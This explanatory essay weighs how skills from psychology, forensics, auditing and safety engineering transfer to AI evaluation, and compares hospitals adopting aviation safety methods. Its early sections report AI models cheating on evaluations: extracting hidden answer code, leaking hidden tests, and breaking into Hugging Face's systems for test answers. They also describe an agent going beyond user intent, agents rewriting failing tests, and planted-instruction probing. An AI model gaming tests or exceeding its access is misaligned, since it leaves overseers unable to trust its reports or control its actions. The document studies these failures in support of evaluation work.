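# Which skills from established safety professions transfer to AI evaluation

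## What AI evaluators do and why more of them are wanted

AI evaluation is the work of testing an AI system and its safeguards, and judging what the results show about its abilities, behaviour and risks. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models, which increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Evaluators test them before release, during internal use by a company, and after something has gone wrong. Developers rely on the findings to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and legislators have begun to write evaluations into law.

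AI evaluation is a young occupation with no standard entry route. Employers therefore look to older professions that involve testing, measuring or inspecting things: safety engineering, penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission), psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits), forensic science and auditing. How much of that experience applies to AI systems depends on what the work involves.

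### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. Among other things, METR examined whether the model could fully automate AI research, which might let AI systems improve faster than people could follow. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" variant (presumably one with safeguards removed), and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text a model writes before it answers.

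Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The score is a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

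The score then depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is the usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the task set can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still had to assess the model, so it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

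### Five tasks, and a coding agent

An evaluation like this one has five tasks: working out what could go wrong, designing the test, probing the system, judging the evidence, and reporting it independently. As a smaller example, suppose a company wants to give an AI coding agent access to its software repository, the shared store that holds the code for all its products. The agent will read and change the code, run the automated tests and submit its changes. An evaluation team has to advise the company whether to grant access.

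The evaluation team first has to imagine how the agent could cause harm. The agent might copy a password from the code into a public log, introduce a security hole, or obey a hostile instruction that an outsider has planted in a bug report. It might also do more than anyone asked. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a model) that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks. The team cannot test for everything, so it has to work out how each failure would lead to damage and which existing safeguard should stop it.

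One worry on that list is that an agent unable to fix a bug will rewrite the test that exposes it. To design a trial of this, the team builds a copy of the repository, chooses bugs of varying difficulty and writes the instructions. It decides beforehand what counts as tampering and how many runs it needs for the tampering rate to be meaningful. METR believes that its own prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

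During probing, testers run the agent through the planned tasks. They also attack it by hiding instructions in files, leaving credentials where it can find them but isn't authorized to use them, and looking for ways around its permissions. Part of the work is elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, so that a poor set-up doesn't make it look harmless when it isn't. Much of this is ordinary engineering. In its 2026 job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for people who can connect models to the software that lets them act, debug unfamiliar systems from logs, and spot bugs in transcripts.

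If the agent tampers with the tests in 6 runs out of 300, the team must read those six transcripts to find out whether the agent misbehaved or the copied repository was broken. It must also decide whether 2% in a copy predicts anything about the live system, and whether the company's own code review would catch the change. The reading alone can overwhelm a team. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. METR's investigators faced about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They used AI for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in usage credits. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that the investigators finished with doubts about whether the AI's reports were truthful.

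Finally, the evaluator reports the findings to the people who decide whether to use the agent, without bending to those who would prefer a particular answer. The engineering department may want the agent installed by Monday, and the vendor certainly does. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose tying every finding to a stated version, set of uses and operating environment. A clean result for this agent in this repository would then not automatically apply to another repository or to next month's version of the agent.

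### Who does the evaluating

Four groups evaluate AI systems, and they differ mostly in who can overrule them. Company staff know their employer's models best, but they answer to the same managers who want to release them. Contracted testers work for the developer or for a customer, as the defence contractor Booz Allen does when it evaluates AI systems for its clients. Government institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, test models for their governments. A fully independent auditor checks a developer against a stated standard and must report its findings to someone other than the developer.

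People sometimes use "red teaming" (authorised adversarial probing), "auditing" and "evaluation" as synonyms and sometimes use them for quite different work, as a speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* complains. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warned that without clear standards, outsiders struggle to verify claims that a product has passed an audit, whoever did the audit.

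In 2023, when METR was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people came to describe it as the companies' auditor. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the results affect a release. The testers also never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks in question).

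By 2026 the access was much better, but the disclaimer remained. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the exercise was not robust formal oversight. The main issue is the developer's consent rather than money, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations and accepts only access and computing credits. Of the fifteen model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. A person hiring "an auditor" for the coding agent should ask what the evaluator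 can see and who can stop publication, both of which METR disclosed about its own work.

### Laws and promises that create demand

Until 2026, almost all outside evaluation happened because a developer agreed to it. That is beginning to change, mainly through the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body officially approved to assess whether an AI system or developer meets stated safety criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the American measures as of October 2026. Irwin's article *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (13 November 2026) adds the Massachusetts bill. Reuters reports the White House deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

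| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot in which up to five approved IVOs assess AI systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | An independent audit of large frontier developers every year, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation of IVOs by 2028; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors with the state by 2029 |
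| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | In conference between the two chambers on 13 November 2026 | A compliance audit every year and an independent risk evaluation of models about every four months |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year by federally licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026; not law | Assessment of the largest developers every six months by licensed IVOs |
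| White House commitment | Voluntary; announced 3 December 2026 | Outside auditors at six companies by 31 December 2026 |

Illinois has the only enacted law that requires developers to undergo an audit. Irwin calls it fairly light touch because it measures companies against their own promises. California provides for approved bodies but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut offers an incentive by letting a company that passes use the verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. The strongest proposals may never take effect. Irwin judged the FRONTIER Act unlikely to pass in the current Congress, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) found that no major federal proposal had become law by 4 December.

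Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, the nearest date on the list, though no statute requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Minimum standards for the internal controls the auditors might examine are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be hiring auditors, or firms that call themselves auditors, before anyone has defined what a competent audit includes.

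### How short the supply is

Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills to staff a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts one. Her sources include Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits. Purser calls ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. This is testimony from people who want the field to grow, and it includes no head count.

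A rough calculation supports them. If the Massachusetts schedule applied to the six companies in the White House commitment, with one model each, it would require about eighteen risk evaluations and six audits a year. METR, among the best-known outside evaluators, published its fifteen model evaluations over three and a half years. It also does much other work, including reviews of companies' risk reports and a *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the agents used inside four developers. But METR says in a job advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would need.

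METR's difficulty in hiring is the most quoted sign of a shortage of AI evaluators. The story comes from an August 2026 Business Insider report, which 金融界 relayed in Chinese in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had 35 staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told the reporter that she would like a team many times larger and that finding people was a bigger constraint than money. METR's advertisement listed a salary of $286,000 to $503,000, consistent with the $500,000 in the Chinese headline. The same month, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A later posting for a computer forensics specialist listed $402,048 to $578,583 (Ottenheimer, *METR DFIR Role*, 2026).

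Those salaries are weaker evidence of a shortage of evaluators than they look. METR competes for the same engineers as the companies it evaluates, and its president, Chris Painter, says that it roughly matches their pay but cannot offer shares. A salary of half a million dollars therefore reflects the market for AI engineers in California at least as much as any scarcity of evaluators. Painter also expects that clear regulation would bring more people over from the AI companies. That would fill vacancies but tie evaluators more closely to the companies they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that already overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing groups as too close to the leading companies. The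 shortage is of qualified people who do not come from the companies being evaluated.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that Britain's AI assurance sector employs 12,500 people, but very few of them are likely to have tested a frontier model. Assurance is a much wider category than frontier evaluation, covering every way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including governance and legal compliance. Developers and users of AI can do it themselves, and third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap is inconsistent about the number of firms, giving 161 in one passage and more than 524 in another. British providers too report difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills, and the government says nobody has yet established exactly what that range is.

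Recruiting from other professions would ease the shortage of evaluators and make them less close to developers, provided that the recruits' skills still work in AI evaluation. Psychologists use the term transfer for applying a skill learned in one setting to perform better in another. A domain-general skill works across subject areas, as when someone comparing two coding agents gives both the same bugs and the same instructions. Domain-specific knowledge, such as knowing that an agent under pressure to make a test pass may edit the test, helps in only one area. METR is betting on transfer with *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, the posting with the higher salary, which seeks forensic investigators for incidents inside AI companies, where the intruder may be the company's own model.

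## How far expertise carries from one field to another

Whether METR is right to bet on forensic investigators depends on how much of their old job recurs in the new one. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share components. Psychologists call this identical-elements (or common-elements) theory, and it remains the best starting point for thinking about transfer. Investigators will still need to reconstruct events from a computer's logs when the intruder is an AI model, but knowing which criminal gang favours which piece of malware will be much less useful.

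Transfer is near when two settings have a lot in common and far when they have little. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of analytic geometry, which ought to help a student with calculus because the subjects overlap. There is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should help with calculus.

Learning in one context can also undermine performance in another, which Perkins and Salomon (1992) call negative transfer in *Transfer of Learning*. A tester used to conventional software, which mostly does the same thing every time, may run each test on an AI system only once. If a coding agent tampers with its tests in 2% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 98% of the time.

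### What counts as a shared component

In 1989 Mark Singley and John Anderson revived the theory in a more precise form, treating a skill as a collection of small if-then rules. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999), Christian Schunn and Anderson used such rules to describe how scientists design experiments. One rule is, roughly, that if a variable has nothing to do with the hypothesis, it should be held constant. The rule isn't tied to a subject, so it ought to work as well in studies of coding agents as in studies of human memory. Other skills apply more narrowly. Schunn and Anderson give the examples of calibrating one particular instrument, which helps in a tiny part of one science, and multiple regression, which helps in several sciences, whereas avoiding confounded variables helps in all of them.

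A general rule can fail to transfer because a person may need subject knowledge to apply it. Schunn and Anderson's example is the advice to investigate anything surprising, which only helps someone who knows what to expect. A forensic examiner may be excellent at following up odd entries but not know which entries in an agent's transcript are odd. People can also have a skill and not think of using it. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, suggest that researchers who have only used a method on problems in their own field may remember it as belonging to that field, and so overlook it elsewhere.

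Fast recognition is probably the part of expertise that transfers least well to a new field. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes an experiment in which a chess master, a good amateur and a novice each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the novice 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, each player placed only two or three correctly. The master's advantage came from knowing many chess patterns, not from a better general memory. Similarly, an experienced software reviewer who can spot a bad code change at a glance may be relying on familiarity with the mistakes people make, and an AI agent's mistakes may look different.

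### Why chess lessons say little about auditors

The best-known evidence against far transfer comes from attempts to make children cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time), then took tests of other abilities, such as intelligence and mathematics. Chess raised scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Music raised them by 0.16 and working-memory training by 0.12.

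These gains were smaller in stronger experiments, which gave the comparison group some other new activity so that novelty and the expectation of improving would affect both groups alike. In the weaker experiments, the comparison group did nothing special. The gain from music training fell from 0.25 standard deviations in the weaker experiments to 0.03 in the stronger ones, and the gain from working-memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study gave its comparison group another activity, and it found an effect of 0.10. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation with either kind of comparison group, which is the near transfer that identical-elements theory predicts.

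The music result is disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of the data behind a 2020 paper by Sala and Gobet, argues that they left out near-transfer gains for the children who learned music but kept them for the active comparison groups. The reanalysis finds a small but statistically significant effect of 0.234 standard deviations, and concludes that music may be an exception to a rule that otherwise holds.

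These studies give an employer little evidence about an auditor with twenty years' experience. They tested whether chess or music raises general ability in children who were beginners. An employer has a narrower question, such as whether an auditor's habit of checking claims against original documents will carry over to AI companies. The auditor's old and new tasks share an obvious component, unlike chess and arithmetic.

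Similar results in adults weaken the objection that these studies tested children. Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses that also covered adults and older people, and found no far transfer in any group after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The chess and music research is therefore a good reason to distrust the argument that someone should be hired because a demanding profession has made them a better thinker in general.

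General cognitive ability may also explain successful career changes. Chess players outscore other people on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, and Sala and Gobet think this is mainly because able people take up chess and do well at it. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald point out in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (2019) that cognitive ability predicts job performance even among people with long experience. So if a few former safety engineers become good AI evaluators, we can't tell from their success alone whether safety engineering taught them the relevant skills or they are simply clever.

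### Experts on unfamiliar ground

Better evidence comes from studies that give the same problem to domain experts, who know the subject, task experts, who are skilled at that kind of work but new to the subject, and novices, who are new to both. Most people who would move into AI evaluation from another profession resemble the task experts. The skill has transferred if task experts do as well as domain experts, but not if they do no better than novices.

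Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry and had to raise crop production after several bad years. In Schunn and Anderson's account of the results, political scientists spent a long time working out the problem and then proposed a few abstract solutions, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union. Only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates, and both groups produced long lists of concrete suggestions with little analysis.

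The chemists were accomplished scientists, but it didn't help. Perhaps, as Schunn and Anderson suggest, they had the necessary reasoning skills but knew too little about Soviet farming to use them. Or drafting agricultural policy may have little in common with chemistry. Either way, scientific eminence is weak evidence that someone can judge, say, how an AI company's managers would respond to a warning.

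Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, used a task closer to the participants' own work. The participants were nine undergraduates, three graduate students, three psychologists with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments in areas other than the senses, and four with similar experience in studying taste and the other senses. Schraagen told them that the maker of Coca-Cola had received complaints about the taste and wanted to find out exactly what people taste when they drink it. They had to design the research while thinking aloud.

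The psychologists from other areas worked through the problem in much the same order as the taste specialists, whereas the undergraduates moved between steps almost at random. The outsiders made up for their lack of knowledge by imagining the experiment taking place and looking for problems. One of them pictured a participant finishing the first drink and realised that its taste might affect the next one. He wondered whether people should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between, but left the matter open because he was "not an expert in that area". He knew from general training that the order of the drinks could distort the results but, unlike a taste researcher, he didn't know what to do about it.

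The taste specialists were also quicker to doubt the question. Before choosing a method, they made about twice as many remarks about the problem itself as the other psychologists. One asked whether complaints about taste were really about taste, and listed other possible causes, such as detergent left in the bottles and poor advertising. Another said that market research could never show what people taste. Many of the undergraduates thought of the "Pepsi challenge", a television advertisement about which cola people prefer, and so answered a different question.

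*How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) concludes that when experts face an unfamiliar problem, the form of their reasoning holds up but its content suffers. Other taste researchers rated designs by experts from outside the field considerably lower than those by taste specialists. The outsiders' designs were logical, but many would not have worked in practice. The groups were tiny, and in the 1990 report Schraagen classified the participants' remarks without a second person checking the classifications. Still, an outsider's plan for testing a coding agent could easily fail in the same way. It might be well controlled and randomised but useless because the agent can tell from the file names that it is in a test.

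### Schunn and Anderson's results, skill by skill

Schunn and Anderson wanted a more typical scientific problem, and they let participants see results and try again. The problem was to explain the spacing effect, in which people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. Participants had to decide between two explanations. One was that memories are tied to the surroundings where a person learned them, and spaced study provides a wider range of surroundings. The other was that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets something to how often that thing tends to come up.

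Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the gap between study sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test. The program used a mathematical model of memory to produce realistic results, and these strongly contradicted the explanation based on surroundings. Four participants were professors who studied memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had published about as much, but almost nothing on memory. The other thirty were undergraduates from various subjects, whom the researchers divided into a stronger and a weaker group by their mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

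| Skill | 4 memory researchers | 6 other psychologists | 30 undergraduates (stronger group; weaker group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the two explanations while designing experiments | All | All | 64%; 6% |
| Broke general rules for choosing values, such as making them far enough apart | Never | Never | 38%; 33% of the time |
| Relied only on opinion for a conclusion about an explanation | None | None | 39%; 33% |
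| Correctly described the effect of each variable | 94% | 82% | 78%; 73% |
| Ran an experiment so easy or hard that every score was extreme | None | 17% | 14%; 25% |
| Chose study gaps and test delays that did not match in scale | Never | Often | Often |

The psychologists from other fields matched the memory researchers on the general skills in the first three rows. Both groups also recognised when the effect of one variable depended on another, while the undergraduates could not tell such patterns from random noise. The psychologists from other fields varied no more than two things at a time, but half of the undergraduates tried to vary more than four.

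The psychologists who did not study memory did worse where the task required knowledge of it. Memory researchers know that many findings hold for one type of memory test and disappear with another, so they varied the type of test more often. Most of the others thought the type of test was irrelevant. The memory researchers also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8 for the other psychologists. All four memory researchers correctly rejected the explanation based on surroundings, but far fewer of the others did, even though their method was good.

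The groups are so small that the 17% in the table is one psychologist out of six. Schunn and Anderson marked differences between groups as noteworthy at p < 0.2, much looser than the usual 0.05, because they had so few experts and did not want to miss real differences. They found no difference between the two groups of professors on a combined score for the general skills, but with ten people, nearly all of them close to the maximum, they could hardly have detected a modest one. The evidence for a gap between professors and undergraduates is much stronger (p < 0.0001). Ability doesn't seem to explain that gap, since the stronger undergraduates did only slightly better overall than the weaker ones, but professors differ from undergraduates in many other ways that might.

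Harrison and Schunn also objected that all the experts in the cola and memory studies were psychologists, so their fields may have been too similar for a proper test. They recruited 11 graduate students in biology and 17 in industrial psychology, and gave everyone a problem from each field, one about bacteria that cause sores on fish and the other about what makes managers' appraisals of their staff objective. The best approach was to change one variable at a time. The graduate students changed 1.23 on average, and a comparison group of 33 undergraduates changed 1.42. On every measure, the graduate students did about as well outside their own field as inside it.

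This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to recruit from other professions, because each person served as their own comparison. But Harrison and Schunn gave the two problems the same underlying structure and told participants which six variables to study. In a real evaluation, evaluators have to identify the variables themselves. It takes experience with AI models to realise that the wording of a prompt might matter, as METR suspects it does for cheating. Both sets of graduate students also interpreted their results poorly, even in their own field, though they did better than the undergraduates.

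*How People Learn* describes a study in which historians and gifted high-school students took a factual test on the American Revolution and then interpreted documents from the period. Historians who specialised in other subjects knew only about a third of the facts, and several students outscored several historians. Yet the specialists in Asia and the Middle Ages read the documents as well as the Americanists did, comparing sources and considering other explanations, while the students mostly didn't know how to interpret them. The facts are also easier to learn than the skill. A medievalist could learn the main events of the revolution in a week, but a student would need longer than that to learn to read documents like a historian.

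Perkins and Salomon, in *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?*, argue that advocates of general strategies and advocates of specialised knowledge both oversimplify how the two interact. The experiments support this. Professionals apply their methods to related work, and the quality of the result depends on whether they, or someone working with them, know the subject.

### When experience leads to sound judgement

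Some experienced people lack the skill they are expected to bring to a new field. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The work must contain regular patterns that make outcomes predictable, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

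James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to perform badly, and auditors had a mixed record. Experts did better when they judged things rather than human behaviour, when problems repeated, and when they could find out whether they had been right. The same person can be reliable at one part of a job and unreliable at another, so a candidate's years of experience mean little until an employer knows which tasks the candidate did and how they learned of their mistakes.

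Some evaluation work meets both conditions. If the copied repository lacks a file that the coding agent needs, an error appears in the log within minutes, and the same kinds of error recur. Much of the probing gives feedback just as fast, because a hidden instruction either takes over the agent or it doesn't. People should get better at these tasks with practice, and a good record at similar work elsewhere is some evidence that they will do them well.

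Reading transcripts offers less favourable conditions for building expertise. A reader who decides that an agent misunderstood its instructions, when it was actually cheating, may never learn of the mistake. A manager can provide that feedback by mixing in transcripts of known cheating and telling readers afterwards which ones they missed. The patterns also change. A new model may cheat more than its predecessors, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a reader's sense of how much cheating to expect could be out of date within a release or two.

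Judging the overall risk meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise. Catastrophes are rare, every new model differs from the last, and the outcome may take years to appear. A correct warning can also prevent the accident that would have confirmed it, if a company responds by adding safeguards. Nobody has therefore had the chance to become an expert at this in Kahneman and Klein's sense, including people who have worked on AI for a long time.

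### Forecasters against AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts in forecasting with experts in the subjects being forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited specialists in AI and other possible causes of catastrophe, along with "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records at predicting world events. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, argued with one another for months and revised their estimates. The typical AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 several times higher than the typical superforecaster did, and the arguments barely narrowed the gap.

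The tournament's forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but by 2025 many of its shorter-range questions had answers. In its follow-up, the institute found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and other abilities, superforecasters more so than specialists. Forecasters who did well on the short-range questions did not clearly lean towards high or low estimates of long-term risk.

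Forecasting skill carried over well enough to match specialist knowledge across a broad set of questions, but not on AI progress, the subject that matters most to an AI evaluator. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or so, which lets them learn from their errors. Their record is good evidence of how well they will predict next year's benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence for their predictions about the end of the century.

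### A four-step check

An employer can use these findings to judge a particular candidate or profession:

1. List the components of the evaluation task, in enough detail that each is something a person does.
2. Mark the components that the candidate has already practised in another job.
3. For each one, write down what a person must know about AI systems in order to do it well.
4. Ask how soon someone doing it badly would find out.

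Suppose an experimental psychologist applies to design the trial to find out whether the coding agent tampers with tests. The psychologist has run experiments on people for fifteen years but has never worked with an AI agent.

| Component | Practised before? | Knowledge of AI or software needed | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping conditions the same between runs | Yes | Which settings affect an agent's behaviour | Fairly quick, if someone repeats the runs |
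| Choosing bugs that are neither too easy nor too hard | In principle | What current agents can do | Within hours, from a pilot run |
| Defining what counts as tampering | Partly, from classifying human behaviour | The ways in which agents cheat | Within days, if two people classify the same transcripts |
| Building the copy of the repository | No | Software engineering | Within minutes |
| Predicting behaviour in the live system from the trial | Partly | How the live system differs from the copy | Months later, or never |

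The psychologist looks like a good choice to lead the design, with an engineer to build the repository and someone who has read many agent transcripts to help define tampering. The second row is the "too easy or too hard" problem that one of Schunn and Anderson's six outsiders ran into, and a small pilot run would expose it early. The last row needs more caution because, after fifteen years of experiments, the psychologist will know to ask whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere, but not how to answer that question for a coding agent. The employer should want evidence from the live system before relying on anyone's prediction, however experienced they are.

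## What happened when hospitals borrowed safety methods from aviation

The four-step check covers the skills one person brings to a new job. Organisations also copy practices such as checklists, drills and rules about who may stop the work, often without hiring anyone who has used them in the original industry. A practice is harder to move than a skill because it depends on other people. *The Influence of Human Factors Training in Air Rescue Service* explains that air rescue services usually train every crew member in teamwork and repeat the training regularly. A doctor who returns from a helicopter crew to a hospital still knows how to challenge a colleague's decision, but may work with people who were never trained to listen to such challenges.

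Hospitals have been copying aviation for more than thirty years, and theirs is probably the best-studied case of one industry borrowing another's safety methods.

### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The captain had not kept track of the fuel, and the other two crew members either did not realise how little was left or failed to make him understand. After several accidents of this kind, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and speak up when something looks wrong.

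Anaesthetists adapted crew resource management training for medicine around 1990, and in health care it became known as crisis resource management. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* describes a typical course, which begins with a lecture or small-group discussion. Participants then handle a realistic simulated emergency and review their performance with a skilled facilitator, often using video.

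*Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) traces surgical checklists to the air accidents of the 1970s. The best known is the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist from 2008, which has 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others are meant to get people talking, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon go over the critical steps of the operation.

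### Eight hospitals, then 101

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced the WHO checklist. The study followed 3,733 patients before the introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The fall in deaths was clearest in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

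Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the months before adoption with about 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

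Ontario's checklists may still have reduced deaths modestly. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is not consistent with a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

Results elsewhere vary just as much. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of every acute hospital in Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms and death rates among other patients did not improve similarly. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it is hard to say how much the checklist contributed to the fall.

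### What team training changes

Training researchers assess whether people liked the training, learned from it and behave differently at work, and whether results improve. *Saving Lives*, a meta-analysis of team training in health care, found gains on all four measures, of between 0.37 and 0.89 standard deviations. It also found 19% fewer medical errors and 15% fewer patient deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Team-trained health care staff can reduce patient deaths by 15 percent* (2016).

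There is less evidence on how crew resource management affects patients. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* summarises a meta-analysis by O'Dea and colleagues of crew resource management courses in acute care. Staff liked the courses, which substantially improved their knowledge and behaviour in the short term but improved their attitudes less. O'Dea and colleagues wanted more research on long-term effects and on patients. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* (2011), Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues were more sceptical, even about behaviour. They considered the health-care evidence inconclusive because the studies had weak designs and few researchers had watched staff at work.

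Many studies rely on participants' own reports. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* gives low grades of C or D to several studies in which staff reported more confidence or better teamwork. *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture* covers a decade of training in one hospital department but leaves the effect on patients to future studies.

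Aviation's own evidence has a similar gap. The studies of airline staff and other workers in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* mostly report better attitudes, greater awareness of what is going on and a clearer understanding of colleagues' roles. Airliners crash too rarely for one airline to tell whether its course has prevented a crash. A hospital that copies the course because it "works in aviation" is therefore relying partly on aviation's general safety record, which has many other causes.

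### Did the first study exaggerate?

Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so their results include the effect of anything else that changed during the year. Hospital staff also knew they were in a study, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. Results were no different when a data collector was in the operating room, but that doesn't rule out an effect of taking part in the study.

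Among the four richer hospitals, complications fell most at one that was already carrying out all six of the tracked safety steps in 94% of operations before it adopted the checklist. Its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, but the share of operations with all six steps stayed at 94%. The improvement must have come from something other than those steps. It may have come from the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or it may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

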